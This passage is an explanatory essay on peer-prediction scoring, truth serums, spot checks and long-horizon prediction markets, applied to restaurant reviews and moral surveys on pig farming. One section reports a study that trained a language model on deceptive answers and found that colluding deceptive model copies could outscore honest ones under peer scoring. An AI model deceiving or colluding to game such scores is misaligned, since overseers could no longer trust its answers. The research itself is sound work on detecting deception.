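Baillon (2017), in *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, has people trade an asset instead of asking them for predictions. The asset's value is the share of yes answers, and whether a person buys or sells reveals their own answer. Suppose the guide offers an asset that pays one dollar times the share of diners who say they liked their meal. Ana, who disliked her meal, thinks the asset is worth 66 cents. A diner who liked his meal thinks it is worth 78 cents. At a price of 72 cents she sells and he buys, and each expects to gain six cents. The price has to lie between their valuations, because at 90 cents they would both sell.

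*Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024) reports an experiment in which such a market motivated people to acquire costly information before answering. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) uses the same idea to combine people's information about events that never resolve.

### What the guarantees assume

The standard proofs assume a *common prior*, meaning that all participants started with the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since observed. Two people who observed the same thing should therefore have the same expectations about others. Lehmann notes that the truth serum's two questions would make this easy to check, but no study has reported doing so. Public datasets show that people often start with very different beliefs.

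Each participant's observation also has to be evidence about what the others observed. If Ana disliked her soup only because she had a cold, she can't infer anything from her dinner about anyone else's, and none of these methods can reward her for reporting her experience honestly. Participants must not collude, and they must care about their expected payment rather than, say, about helping the restaurant.

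Some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. Waggoner and Chen prove that if the sponsor neither knows nor assumes anything about how the participants' information is related, no payment rule can always make honesty strictly best. They consider one expert among people who know nothing. The others give the same reports whatever the expert has seen, so a report that is best for her after one observation is just as good after any other. This is a problem for a sponsor who wants forecasts, because the forecaster worth paying is often the one who knows something nobody else does.

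### Everyone says the same thing

Even when all the assumptions hold, honesty is usually only one of several equilibria. In an *uninformative equilibrium*, everyone earns the reward by giving the same report without examining the question, and nobody gains by being the only honest one. If all the diners say "liked" without tasting anything, the 2005 method turns each report into a forecast of 0.78. Because the other diner always says "liked" too, each forecast receives a Brier penalty of only 0.05, whereas honest diners would average a penalty of 0.18.

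The truth serum has the same problem in a milder form. If everyone says "liked" and predicts that everyone else will, every score is zero. The average score is also zero when everyone is honest, because the average information score and the average prediction score cancel out. Diners who skip the meal and all say "liked" therefore score as well, on average, as diners who eat it and answer honestly.

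Waggoner and Chen show that any mechanism that scores reports without observing the answer has an uninformative equilibrium if the list of possible reports is finite. If we ignore what the participants know, we have an ordinary game with finitely many moves, and every such game has an equilibrium. If everyone plays that equilibrium regardless of what they have seen, nobody can gain by using their own information. One remedy Waggoner and Chen mention is to verify a small random share of the answers.

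Later designs make the uninformative equilibria pay less than honesty by asking each person several similar questions. In *correlated agreement*, two diners review the same set of restaurants. Ana gains a point if her answer about one restaurant matches her colleague's answer about the same restaurant, and loses a point if it matches his answer about a different one. Using the numbers from before:

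| | Chance of a match on the same restaurant | Chance of a match on different restaurants | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.670 | 0.625 | 0.045 |
| Ana always says "liked", her colleague is honest | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |
| Both always say "liked" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

Paying for agreement alone would rank these the other way round.

More general methods base payments on *mutual information*, a measure of how much one person's reports tell you about the other's. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) requires such a measure to be zero when the two sets of reports are unrelated, and never to rise when someone distorts her reports. For yes/no questions, one such measure is the square of $ad-bc$, where $a$ and $d$ are the chances that both people say yes and that both say no, and $b$ and $c$ are the chances of the two kinds of disagreement.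 For the honest diners, $ad-bc=0.585\times0.085-0.165^2=0.0225$. If Ana replaces a tenth of her answers with coin tosses, $ad-bc$ falls by a tenth. If she reverses all her answers, $ad-bc$ changes sign but its square stays the same, so she earns as much as when she was honest. The sponsor therefore needs another way to tell which answer means yes.

### Where the theory stands

The guide can't observe these chances, so it has to estimate them from the reports. Aznag and colleagues show that with three or fewer shared questions, no payment can equal any useful measure of mutual information on average. With four or five yes/no questions, only the squared measure above works, apart from rescaling. With six, other measures become possible. A method that stops after a random number of questions can use fewer than three on average, although it sometimes needs many more.

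These guarantees also concern average scores, so honesty may not be the best strategy if the sponsor pays a bonus only to people above a threshold. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, use the example of the *peer truth serum*, which gives more points for matching on a rare answer. If 25% of meals disappoint, two diners who match on "disliked" get $1/0.25=4$ points each, and two who match on "liked" get $1/0.75\approx1.33$. An honest diner expects 1.12 points per restaurant, against 1.00 for one who always says "disliked". But if the guide gives a prize to anyone who gets 4 points on a randomly chosen restaurant, the honest diner has only an 8.5% chance of winning, and the one who always says "disliked" has a 25% chance.

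Zhang and colleagues ask for a stronger property, *stochastic dominance*, which means that whatever score a forecaster needs to reach, honesty gives the best chance of reaching it. A sponsor can always get this property with the fixed-prize lottery that keeps cautious forecasters honest in an audit. But the lottery makes scores noisier, which makes it harder to tell from them who made an effort. For yes/no questions, Zhang and colleagues propose a less noisy method. It fixes in advance how many yes answers each person's sheet will contain and flips randomly chosen answers to reach that number, so saying yes too often brings no advantage.

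Rankings can be scored more simply. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask people to rank several items and pay them for each pair they put in the same order as another randomly chosen participant. They prove that honest ranking is stochastically dominant if each person's private impressions are more likely to put any two items in their true order than in reverse, and if people have no reason beforehand to expect one item to beat another. A ranking of anonymous dishes might meet the second condition, but if one dish is known to come from a famous restaurant, a diner who disliked it may earn more by ranking it highly anyway.

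### What people do when they face these scores

Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of them yet. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, online workers repeatedly played a very simple version of the 2005 method. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while workers on a fixed wage were more honest. Lehmann adds that the game was unusually easy to exploit and that honesty took no effort, which favoured the fixed wage.

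Results for the truth serum look better, but in most of the studies researchers told people that honesty would maximise their pay without explaining the formula. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Paying for each recognised name led people to claim more of the invented ones, and adding the truth serum with its assurance removed almost all of this effect. The assurance alone could have done that. It may also be false, because honesty maximises pay only if the other participants are honest and the method's assumptions hold. In one of the experiments, people who saw only their scores, without the assurance, also claimed fewer invented names as the survey went on, which is some evidence that the scoring itself encourages honesty.

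There is almost no work on long-range forecasts. Lehmann describes one attempt, from 2020, in which the forecasters in every group did worse on average than random guessing.

### Scoring language models against one another

Training can adjust a language model to whatever score it receives, so nobody has to explain the formula to it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Its method is close to the 2005 method, except that a language model supplies the probabilities that the sponsor would otherwise calculate.

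Several models answer the same question. The algorithm takes one answer as the source, $A_s$, and another as the target, $A_t$. A separate model, which the paper calls the expert, estimates how likely the target answer is before and after reading the source. The source's author receives

$$\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log\Pr(A_t).$$

If reading the source raises the expert's probability for the target from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, the score is $\ln5$, or about 1.6. The algorithm repeats this calculation for every pair of answers and every expert. If everyone has the same prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives higher scores. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for participants with different priors, provided there are many participants and experts, and their priors all come from the same population and don't differ too widely.

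The team collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. For the training experiment, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the Llama model. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

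A small expert was an advantage in evaluation too. Model judges did worse than random guessing at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a gap of more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can often predict the target answer without help, so an honest source adds little. In a separate test, they compared the scores of individual answers with whether those answers were correct:

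| Size of the expert or judge | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues caution that even a good score tends to correlate only weakly with a simple right-or-wrong label. Still, with the largest expert, peer prediction tended to favour wrong answers. A sponsor has to choose an expert of the right size, and they suggest testing candidates on questions with known answers.

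Their theorems cover only a single participant who deviates from honesty, and they say collusion needs more research. In one test with four copies of the same model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies outscored the honest ones when they made up at least half the group. A 360-million-parameter expert did better, but gave mixed results when three of the four copies were deceptive. Models with similar training data might also make the same mistakes without colluding, and the score could reward those mistakes too.

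Every question in the dataset had a checkable answer. Qiu and colleagues withheld the answers from the scoring and used them afterwards to measure accuracy, which is how they know that the method worked, though unevenly across subjects. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The scores were also generally better at detecting deception in scientific and technical subjects, and the team suspects that this is because priors differ less there. The experiments can't show what the scores would track on a question with no checkable answer.

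### Checking one forecaster against herself

A sponsor with only one forecaster can still ask her related questions and check whether her answers are consistent. If she says that a restaurant has a 60% chance of being open in 2028 and a 60% chance of being closed, at least one of these forecasts is wrong. Her expected Brier penalties on the two questions total at least 0.02 more than if she had reported the true probabilities, whatever those are.

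Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten such checks. One of them requires that

$$F(P)=F(P\mid Q)\,F(Q)+F(P\mid \text{not }Q)\,(1-F(Q)),$$

where $F$ is the forecaster's probability. Suppose she gives the restaurant a 40% chance of surviving if its chef leaves and 80% if the chef stays, and thinks the chef is equally likely to do either. She should then give it a 60% chance overall.

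Paleka and colleagues measure each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster in a market that pays by the logarithmic score. If the forecaster gives 60% to both a statement and its opposite, a trader can move both prices to 50% without knowing which is true. The trader loses $\ln(0.6/0.5)=0.18$ on the one that turns out true and gains $\ln(0.5/0.4)=0.22$ on the other, for a guaranteed profit of 0.04. They count a check as failed if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, which corresponds to giving 50% and 60% to two opposite outcomes.

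"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" tested forecasters built on eight language models, using questions that had resolved by August 2024. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, while other checks correlated only weakly with accuracy. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign when no answers are available yet. The paper also provides 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

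The correlation may exist because more capable models are better at both forecasting and logic. When Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies, it improved on the checks they had optimised for but not on the others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. Even perfect consistency would not guarantee accuracy. A forecaster convinced that nearly every new restaurant will last for decades can pass all ten checks if she works out the consequences correctly.

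## On moral questions, do these scores reward conformity?

Peer scoring works only if something links people's answers. Diners can predict one another's answers because they ate food from the same kitchen. When a ministry asks whether it is wrong to keep a sow in a stall where she can't turn round, something else has to provide that link.

We can reuse the numbers from the restaurant example. Suppose that states A and B are equally likely, and that 90% of people call the stall wrong in A and 60% in B. Mette calls the stall wrong, so she should expect 78% of the others to call it wrong too. If she had found it acceptable, she should have expected 66% of them to call it wrong.

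State A could be the moral fact that the stall is wrong, which most people notice. It could be a shared culture, if Danes grew up on stories that made them fond of pigs. Or it could be that Danes would condemn the stall after two weeks of informed discussion, and their present answers already lean that way. The probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 can be the same in all three cases, and the payments depend only on what people report. The ministry can learn from a high score that Mette's answers go together with other people's, but not which of these explanations is correct.

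It could test the third reading by running the deliberation on a random sample of questions, but it has no similar test for the first. Polling another country wouldn't provide one, because two countries that agree may share either an insight or a prejudice.

A person's own view may also have no link to other people's views. Suppose everybody already knows that 75% of Danes call the stall wrong, and Mette regards her own view as a personal conviction. Then she learns nothing from it about what others think, just as Ana learned nothing about other people's views from her dinner when she had a cold, so peer scoring can't reward Mette for honesty.

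The proofs also assume that people care only about the payment. Lehmann points out that an adviser with political beliefs may care what the sponsor does with her answer. Mette may refuse to call cruelty acceptable for a few dollars, which would protect her answer from pressure to conform. But if she wants the stalls banned, she may also call every other practice on the ministry's list wrong, including some she is unsure about.

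### When a quick reaction pays better

Most peer methods treat each person as having one private impression of each question. On moral questions, people often have two, an immediate reaction and a verdict they reach after some thought.

Suppose the ministry shows Mette and a colleague photographs of fifty farming practices, each with a page of explanation, and asks whether each practice is acceptable. Their quick reactions depend mostly on how bloody the photograph is, and the two of them agree 95% of the time. Reading the page and thinking it over takes each of them 2 dollars' worth of time per practice, and their considered verdicts agree 70% of the time. Reflection can easily reduce agreement, as it did among the New Zealand jurors who polarised over assisted dying. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that half of the quick reactions and half of the considered verdicts are "acceptable",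 and that the blood in a photograph is unrelated to anyone's considered verdict.

| | Both give quick reactions | Both give considered verdicts | One gives each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match on the same practice | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Correlated agreement score | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Squared measure of mutual information | 0.051 | 0.010 | 0 |

Correlated agreement and mutual information give no reward for answering every question the same way. But they reward quick reactions as well as honest verdicts, because both vary from one photograph to the next.

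At 40 dollars a point under correlated agreement, Mette and her colleague each earn 18 dollars per practice from their quick reactions. If both think, each earns 8 dollars and spends 2, which leaves 6. If only Mette thinks, her answers no longer correlate with her colleague's, and she loses 2 dollars per practice. Considered answers are also an equilibrium, since she would earn nothing by reacting quickly while her colleague thought. But both are better off when neither thinks, and they can end up there without coordinating, because the quick reaction comes first and costs nothing. Raising the pay to 400 dollars a point makes this worse, increasing the advantage of not thinking from 12 dollars to 102.

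The Bayesian truth serum's average score is zero whichever kind of answer everyone gives, so it doesn't pay extra for the closer match. People therefore do better giving the kind of answer that saves them 2 dollars' worth of time.

Quick reactions don't always earn more than considered verdicts. If quick reactions matched only 60% of the time, they would earn 4 dollars under correlated agreement, while considered verdicts would earn 6. But the ministry can't tell from the reports which case it is in.

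### Why spot checks alone can do better

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves a general version of this. Its main example is students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort and gives a *high-quality signal* of its merit, or glance at its length, formatting and grammar, which takes no effort and gives a *low-quality signal*. In the simplest version of the model, the low-quality signal is unrelated to merit and identical for every student. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) lets the low-quality signal be some guide to merit, but assumes that students' low-quality signals agree more closely than their high-quality ones.

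They consider every method that pays people based only on their reports, needs no prior knowledge of how those reports are related, and works for three or more people. They prove that for any such method, there are situations in which some other equilibrium pays at least one person more than honest, careful grading does. The proof takes two patterns of answers that the method can elicit, one of which pays better, and supposes that the better-paying pattern comes from the glance. Because the method pays the same for a pattern wherever it came from, glancing pays more than careful reading. If careful reading takes effort, then even when the two patterns are identical, every student prefers the equilibrium in which nobody reads.

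A teacher can get around this by having an assistant grade some of the essays. She still has to pay for the essays that the assistant doesn't grade, and Gao and colleagues find that a flat fee is more useful there than a peer score. The farming example shows why.

Suppose a deliberating panel judges a random share of the fifty practices. Considered verdicts match the panel's 70% of the time and quick reactions match it half the time, so on a checked practice thinking earns 8 dollars on average and not thinking earns nothing. If the ministry pays a flat fee for the rest, thinking is worth its 2-dollar cost once the panel checks 25% of the practices, whatever the colleague does. If the ministry pays the peer score on the unchecked practices instead, each person still makes 6 dollars per practice, after the cost of thinking, when everyone thinks. When nobody does, each makes 18 dollars on every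 unchecked practice, and the panel has to check two thirds of the practices before the average across all of them falls to 6. The panel has to check more because it must first offset the peer score's incentive to give quick reactions.

Their theorem covers any peer method under which, if there were no checks and thinking took no effort, everyone would still do better by coordinating on the low-effort signal. Making honesty the best-paying equilibrium under these methods takes at least as much checking as a flat fee needs to make honesty the best strategy whatever others do. They show that the condition holds for methods from a dozen papers, including plain payment for agreement, correlated agreement, and Witkowski and Parkes's truth serum for small groups if it uses a symmetric rule such as the Brier score. Prelec's original serum falls outside the class because it needs a very large group,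 and the 2005 method because it needs a known prior. The same researchers had used the flat-fee scheme for three years in a large university class, and report that it worked well.

### The reply from spot-check equivalence

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. It rates a peer method by its spot-check equivalence, the share of answers a sponsor would have to check to motivate people equally well. A method that motivates people as well as checking 30% of the answers scores 30%.

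In one simulation, 50 workers labelled 500 items, choosing among four labels, with error rates taken from a real labelling project. When the workers made a moderate effort, plain payment for agreement did better than checking 60% of the answers, and correlated agreement did almost as well as checking 50%. Peer methods did much worse when everyone made little effort, because each worker's score then depended on colleagues who were mostly guessing.

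Xu and colleagues give three reasons why their results differ from the earlier theorem by Gao and colleagues. The theorem assumes that payments are added up question by question, whereas a sponsor can motivate people more cheaply with a tournament that pays by rank. It also holds the payment for a checked answer fixed, although a sponsor can check fewer answers and pay more for each. And it assumes that people who make no effort all receive the same signal. Xu and colleagues add that the theorem starts from cases in which the peer score has a spot-check equivalence of zero, so unsurprisingly, adding the score doesn't help.

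The first two points matter less for Mette than the third. A tournament pays out the same total however people answer, so the group would no longer earn more by giving quick reactions. But everyone would still save the effort of thinking, and anyone who reflected while the others didn't would probably rank near the bottom. If the ministry pays ten times as much for checked answers, it needs to check only 2.5% of the practices under the flat-fee scheme, but still about 13% under the mixed scheme with its peer payments unchanged.

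Third, the simulation assumes that people who don't think pick labels at random, independently of one another, and have no low-effort signal to share. People who haven't thought about a moral question rarely answer at random, because they can go by their feelings and local custom. Xu and colleagues accept that where low-effort signals exist, the argument may be a very strong criticism of peer prediction. In their example, people rating a language model's answers can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative far more easily than whether it is true.

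They also describe a remedy that Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck proposed in 2018, which pays people who have made an effort when they predict what the others will say at a glance. After reading the page, Mette can still guess how people will react to a bloody photograph, but someone who has only seen the photograph can't guess her verdict. The remedy could distinguish effort from haste, but not good reasoning from a doctrine that takes effort to apply, since people trained in the same doctrine could also agree on verdicts that an outsider couldn't guess.

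### Does the truth serum favour the majority?

Schoenegger (2021), in *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge*, recommends the Bayesian truth serum for surveys on philosophical questions partly because it doesn't pay people for guessing the popular answer. In his example, two people in a group of five think John Locke was a better philosopher than Mary Astell, and three think the opposite. Both answers are slightly more common than the group's geometric mean predictions of 36.45% and 57.29%. The minority who favor Locke get an information score of 0.09, higher than the majority's 0.05.

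This is a good answer to the charge that the serum pays people for siding with the majority. It doesn't follow that every minority is safe. Suppose Mette believes that nobody should keep pigs for food at all. She has looked up the polls, knows that 2% of Danes agree with her, and predicts 2%. Her score depends on what everyone else predicts:

| What the others predict for her view | Information score if she is honest | Information score if she joins the 98% |
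|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.92 | 0.03 |

A dissenter scores well if her view is more common than people predict, and badly if it is less common than they predict. A few reformers who are often on television could easily score badly, because their visibility can lead people to overestimate how many share their view. Predicting other people's answers accurately gives her no extra reason to report her own view, because she earns the same prediction score whichever answer she gives.

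Prelec's theorem assumes that people who hold a view give higher estimates of its popularity than people who don't. Schoenegger notes that psychologists have found this tendency, called the *false consensus effect*, many times, in minorities as well as majorities. Most respondents may therefore fit the theory reasonably well. But the theorem doesn't cover a reformer who has learned exactly how unusual she is, or anyone who reached an opinion through an argument that few others have heard. Waggoner and Chen's lone expert, whose colleagues know nothing of what she knows, is in a similar position.

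Groups that start with different expectations cause a second problem. Suppose half the respondents live in towns and predict that 80% of Danes will call the stall wrong, while the other half live in farming districts and predict 30%. The geometric mean of the predictions is 49% for "wrong" and 37% for "acceptable". A townswoman who finds the stall acceptable may take her own view as evidence that others share it, and lower her estimate to 75%. If she also knows what the farmers predict, and thinks they are mistaken, she expects "wrong" to score $\ln(0.75/0.49)=0.43$ and her honest answer to score $\ln(0.25/0.37)=-0.40$. Similarly, a farmer who thinks the stall wrong, and expects 35% of Danes to agree, expects to score $-0.34$ for answering honestly and 0.55 for calling the stall acceptable.

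Both dissenters therefore expect to earn more by giving the usual answer where they live. This could not happen if the two groups had a common prior, because neither could then know what the other expects and still disagree with it. Communities often disagree in this way on moral questions. Something similar can happen with factual forecasts. Lehmann reports that in a 2019 survey of experts on future energy prices, honest answers did not maximise people's expected reward.

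### Is the surprisingly popular answer right?

Prelec and two colleagues proposed in 2017 using the same data to identify the correct answer, in addition to rewarding honest ones. Their rule picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one more people give than the group predicted on average.

Suppose 40% of a group know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the others think it is Sydney. Those who know also know that the mistake is common, so they predict that only 40% will say Canberra. The others can't see why anyone would say Canberra, so they predict 10%. The average prediction is 22%. The actual share is higher, so the rule picks Canberra even though most people got it wrong. This depends on the truth having some influence on opinion, so that more people would say Canberra if it were the capital than if it weren't.

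Some moral disagreements are like this. Suppose 40% of respondents accept stalls because they have seen the wounds that sows inflict on each other in groups, while the others have never heard of these wounds. With the same predictions as before, "acceptable" is surprisingly popular, so the rule selects the view of the people who know more. They may still be wrong about stalls, but the ministry has learned that the others don't know a relevant fact.

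The same percentages can arise even if nobody knows more than anyone else. Suppose 40% privately think foreign farm workers deserve less protection than Danes, but the average prediction is again 22% because few of them say so. The prejudice would then be surprisingly popular, and the rule would declare it correct. People underestimate how common a view is when those who hold it keep quiet, whether or not they have good grounds for it. If a reformer campaigns openly, her view may never be surprisingly popular, even if later generations come to agree with her.

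The rule can find moral truths only if people are more likely to believe a moral claim because it is true, and there is no list of moral questions with known answers to test this against. It is easier to test whether the rule predicts what people would endorse on reflection. A ministry that wanted to know this about Danes could ask the members of a deliberative poll on the first morning for their answers and their predictions of each other's answers, then check whether the surprisingly popular answers had gained support by the last afternoon. Even if they usually had, the rule would only be forecasting how deliberation changes opinion, and the ministry would know how far to trust it only because it had run some deliberations.

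### What the experiments found

In most tests of the truth serum, researchers only assure participants that an algorithm rewards honesty, which Lehmann calls the *intimidation method*. These tests provide little evidence of what people would do if they understood the score, or whether they would coordinate on quick reactions.

The largest test, by Frank and colleagues in 2017, had 8,765 participants. They asked people online to flip coins and roll dice and report the results, and paid them extra for reporting heads and high numbers. The instructions reduced over-reporting of these results, and showing people their scores as they went along added little. Lehmann objects that this setting suits the serum poorly, because everyone knows how often coins come up heads and can answer without flipping one.

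Schoenegger then tried the serum on philosophical questions. He recruited 425 people online and kept the 402 who passed an attention check. The control group of 191 answered seven questions, each on a scale of agreement. The other 211 also predicted how the answers would be distributed, read the instructions about the algorithm, and could win a £1 bonus by scoring in the top third. The two groups' answers differed significantly on four questions, which concerned knowing how to do something, nudging, the nature of truth, and determinism. They did not differ significantly on the other three, which concerned modesty, the permissibility of torture, and moral responsibility.

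The evidence for even the four differences was weak. The main test treated the control group's answers as the exact expected pattern, ignoring their sampling error. A test that allowed for sampling error in both groups found differences on two questions, and a third test found none. The truth-serum group also spent longer on the survey, 13.6 minutes on average against 8.3, but Schoenegger attributes this to the extra predictions they had to make, so it isn't a sign that they thought harder about torture.

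Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to repeat the result in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), a *registered report*, meaning that reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. They assigned 706 people to four groups and gave them the same seven questions. One group received ordinary pay, one could win a bonus for unspecified "quality", one made predictions alongside its answers for no bonus, and one received the full truth serum. The truth-serum group didn't differ significantly from the ordinary-pay group on any question, although the modesty question only narrowly missed the strict threshold. The average difference was 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.117 in the first study.

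Schoenegger and Verheyen count this as a failed replication. Their study was too small to detect slight effects reliably, so they don't conclude that the serum is useless. Compared with ordinary pay, making predictions by itself changed the answers to one question, the one about truth. If asking people what others think can change the views they report, the prediction half of the serum may influence the moral judgments a sponsor wants to measure.

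A null result on torture is hard to interpret because the people on ordinary pay may have been honest already, or both groups may have hidden the same things. *Incentives in surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2022) found a pattern that fits the first explanation. The Bayesian truth serum made no difference to answers about health and well-being until the researchers introduced a bias by preselecting one answer. It then made people somewhat less likely to keep that answer on the well-being questions.

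Two donation experiments that Lehmann reviews come closest to testing moral candour against something real. In each, the researchers compared what people said they would give with what a similar group did when the money was at stake:

| | Real donation | Hypothetical question | Hypothetical question with truth-serum instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec (2013), share of earnings given | 44% | 77% | 47% |
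| Barrage and Lee (2010), share voting to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The instructions removed nearly all of the exaggeration in the first experiment and about a third of it in the second, where warning people about the bias worked equally well. The results are encouraging for a sponsor who fears that people will say what sounds generous. But they concern what people would do with their own money, and a person can report that honestly without having reflected on what she ought to do.

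In a later registered report with 877 participants, people who received the serum agreed with socially undesirable statements less often than people on ordinary incentives did. The researchers had predicted the opposite, since people should have admitted to more such views if the serum made them more candid.

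## Can a market price a judgment that is decades away?

A sponsor who distrusts scores based on other people's reports can wait for a real answer. Suppose the ministry sells "yes" shares that pay one dollar if a panel of Danes, after two weeks of informed discussion in 2056, concludes that nobody should keep pigs for food. A "no" share pays one dollar if the panel concludes otherwise, and it costs one dollar minus the price of a "yes" share. This question has a date, a deliberation procedure and a resolver, but traders must put their money in now and wait thirty years for any payout.

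At 5% a year, one dollar grows to 4.32 dollars in thirty years, so a guaranteed dollar in 2056 is worth about 23 cents today. Suppose a "yes" share that pays one dollar in 2056 if the answer is yes costs 50 cents, and a trader believes the probability of yes is 0.7. Her expected payout is 70 cents in 2056, which is worth 16 cents today, so she doesn't buy, although she thinks the price is 20 points too low.

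A trader who assigns probability $p$ to "yes" and values a dollar at resolution at $d$ today buys "yes" only if its price is below $pd$. She buys "no" only if the price of "yes" is above $1-(1-p)d$. The gap between these two prices is $1-d$, whatever she believes.

| Years until resolution | Today's value of a dollar | Prices of "yes" at which a trader who believes 0.7 does nothing |
|---|---|---|
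| 1 | 95 cents | 67 to 71 cents |
| 10 | 61 cents | 43 to 82 cents |
| 30 | 23 cents | 16 to 93 cents |

Even a few months can be too long for a market to price an event accurately. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, a blog post by a software founder, compares two betting exchanges on whether the Seattle Seahawks would win the next Super Bowl. Polymarket's price implied a 10.5% chance and Kalshi's 8.5%. A "no" share on Polymarket cost 89.5 cents and, if Kalshi's price was right, would pay an average of 91.5 cents at settlement nine months later. The expected gain was 2 cents, but government bonds would have earned about 2.9 cents on the same money.

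### Paying traders to wait

An exchange can pay interest on the stakes. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250. It paid 4.05% when it introduced the scheme, and it can change the rate at any time. Polymarket pays 4.00%, which can also change, but only on selected markets. In March 2026 it listed thirteen of these, all on elections, political leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine, and none ran beyond the 2028 US election cycle.

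Quantcha credits this interest for the depth of Polymarket's market on whether JD Vance will win in 2028. It takes about $600,000 of orders to move that market's price by a tenth of a point. In the Seahawks market, $30,000 would have bought every "no" share on offer. Interest may not explain the whole difference, since a presidential race also attracts more attention.

For the pig question, the ministry could invest the dollar behind each pair of shares and give the winner everything in 2056. Suppose a trader thinks "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. If the ministry's investment also earns 5%, the winner gets 4.32 dollars, and she will pay up to 70 cents for "yes". If it earns 3.5%, she won't trade at any "yes" price between 45 and 81 cents. Small differences in the rate matter a great deal over thirty years, and an exchange that can change its rate at any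 time has not committed to what she would receive in 2056.

Another remedy is to price the shares in units of a stock index fund. A "yes" share then costs, say, half a unit and pays one unit, so anyone who would have held the fund anyway loses nothing by waiting. But the price is biased if the panel's answer is related to how well the fund does. Suppose a unit will be worth 4 dollars if the world is prosperous in 2056 and 2 dollars if it is poor, with equal chances. The panel condemns pig farming with probability 0.8 in the prosperous world and 0.4 in the poor one, so the overall probability is 0.6. A "yes" share is worth

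$$0.5\times0.8\times4+0.5\times0.4\times2=2\text{ dollars}$$

on average, and a unit of the fund is worth 3. A risk-neutral trader will therefore pay two thirds of a unit, and the price will read 67%. A cautious trader cares less about extra money in a world where she is already rich, which pulls the price back down, so the ministry can't easily tell how much to correct.

Neither remedy makes the pig market attractive to a skilled trader. Buying something worth 70 for 50 earns 40% more than the fund, but over thirty years that is only 1.1% a year. She would earn the full 40% in one year from the same mispricing in a one-year market, so she will correct that one first.

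### Chains of short contracts

The ministry could instead run thirty contracts in sequence, each lasting one year. The first pays the price of the second in 2027, the second pays the price of the third in 2028, and so on until the last, which pays according to the panel's verdict. A trader who expects the price to rise from 50 to 70 cents within a year has a good reason to buy, because the contract guarantees her the market price in 2027. With an ordinary thirty-year share, she would have to find a buyer that year.

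Shorter contracts don't remove the discount, however. If the stakes earn nothing, a trader will pay for each contract at most the price she expects for the next one, divided by 1.05. Over thirty contracts, this reduces 70 cents to the same 16 cents as before. The stakes in a chain of contracts therefore need to be invested too.

Even if stakes are invested, a trader who puts the probability at 0.7 profits next year only if other traders have moved towards her view by then. If she expects the price to stay at 50 cents until 2055, she has no reason to buy before the last contract. Good arguments may not persuade the others. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and *superforecasters* (generalists with excellent forecasting records) debated threats to humanity for four months. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts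 of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

Somebody also has to open a new contract every year. If there is a 2% chance each year that a government loses interest or an exchange closes, the chain has a 55% chance of lasting thirty years. If traders stop expecting the panel to meet, the payouts they expect depend only on the market's later forecasts.

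### If the panel never meets

Long-dated contracts often need a rule for what happens if nobody ever produces the answer. A natural choice is to cancel the bets and refund the stakes, with any interest. Let $s$ be the chance that the panel completes its work and $a$ the chance that it then says yes. A trader who buys "yes" at price $q$ expects to gain

$$s\,(a-q)+(1-s)\times0 .$$

This is zero when $q=a$, so the price settles at the chance of a yes *given that the question resolves*. A small $s$, like a low audit rate, reduces her reward for finding out more but doesn't change the price at which she stops buying.

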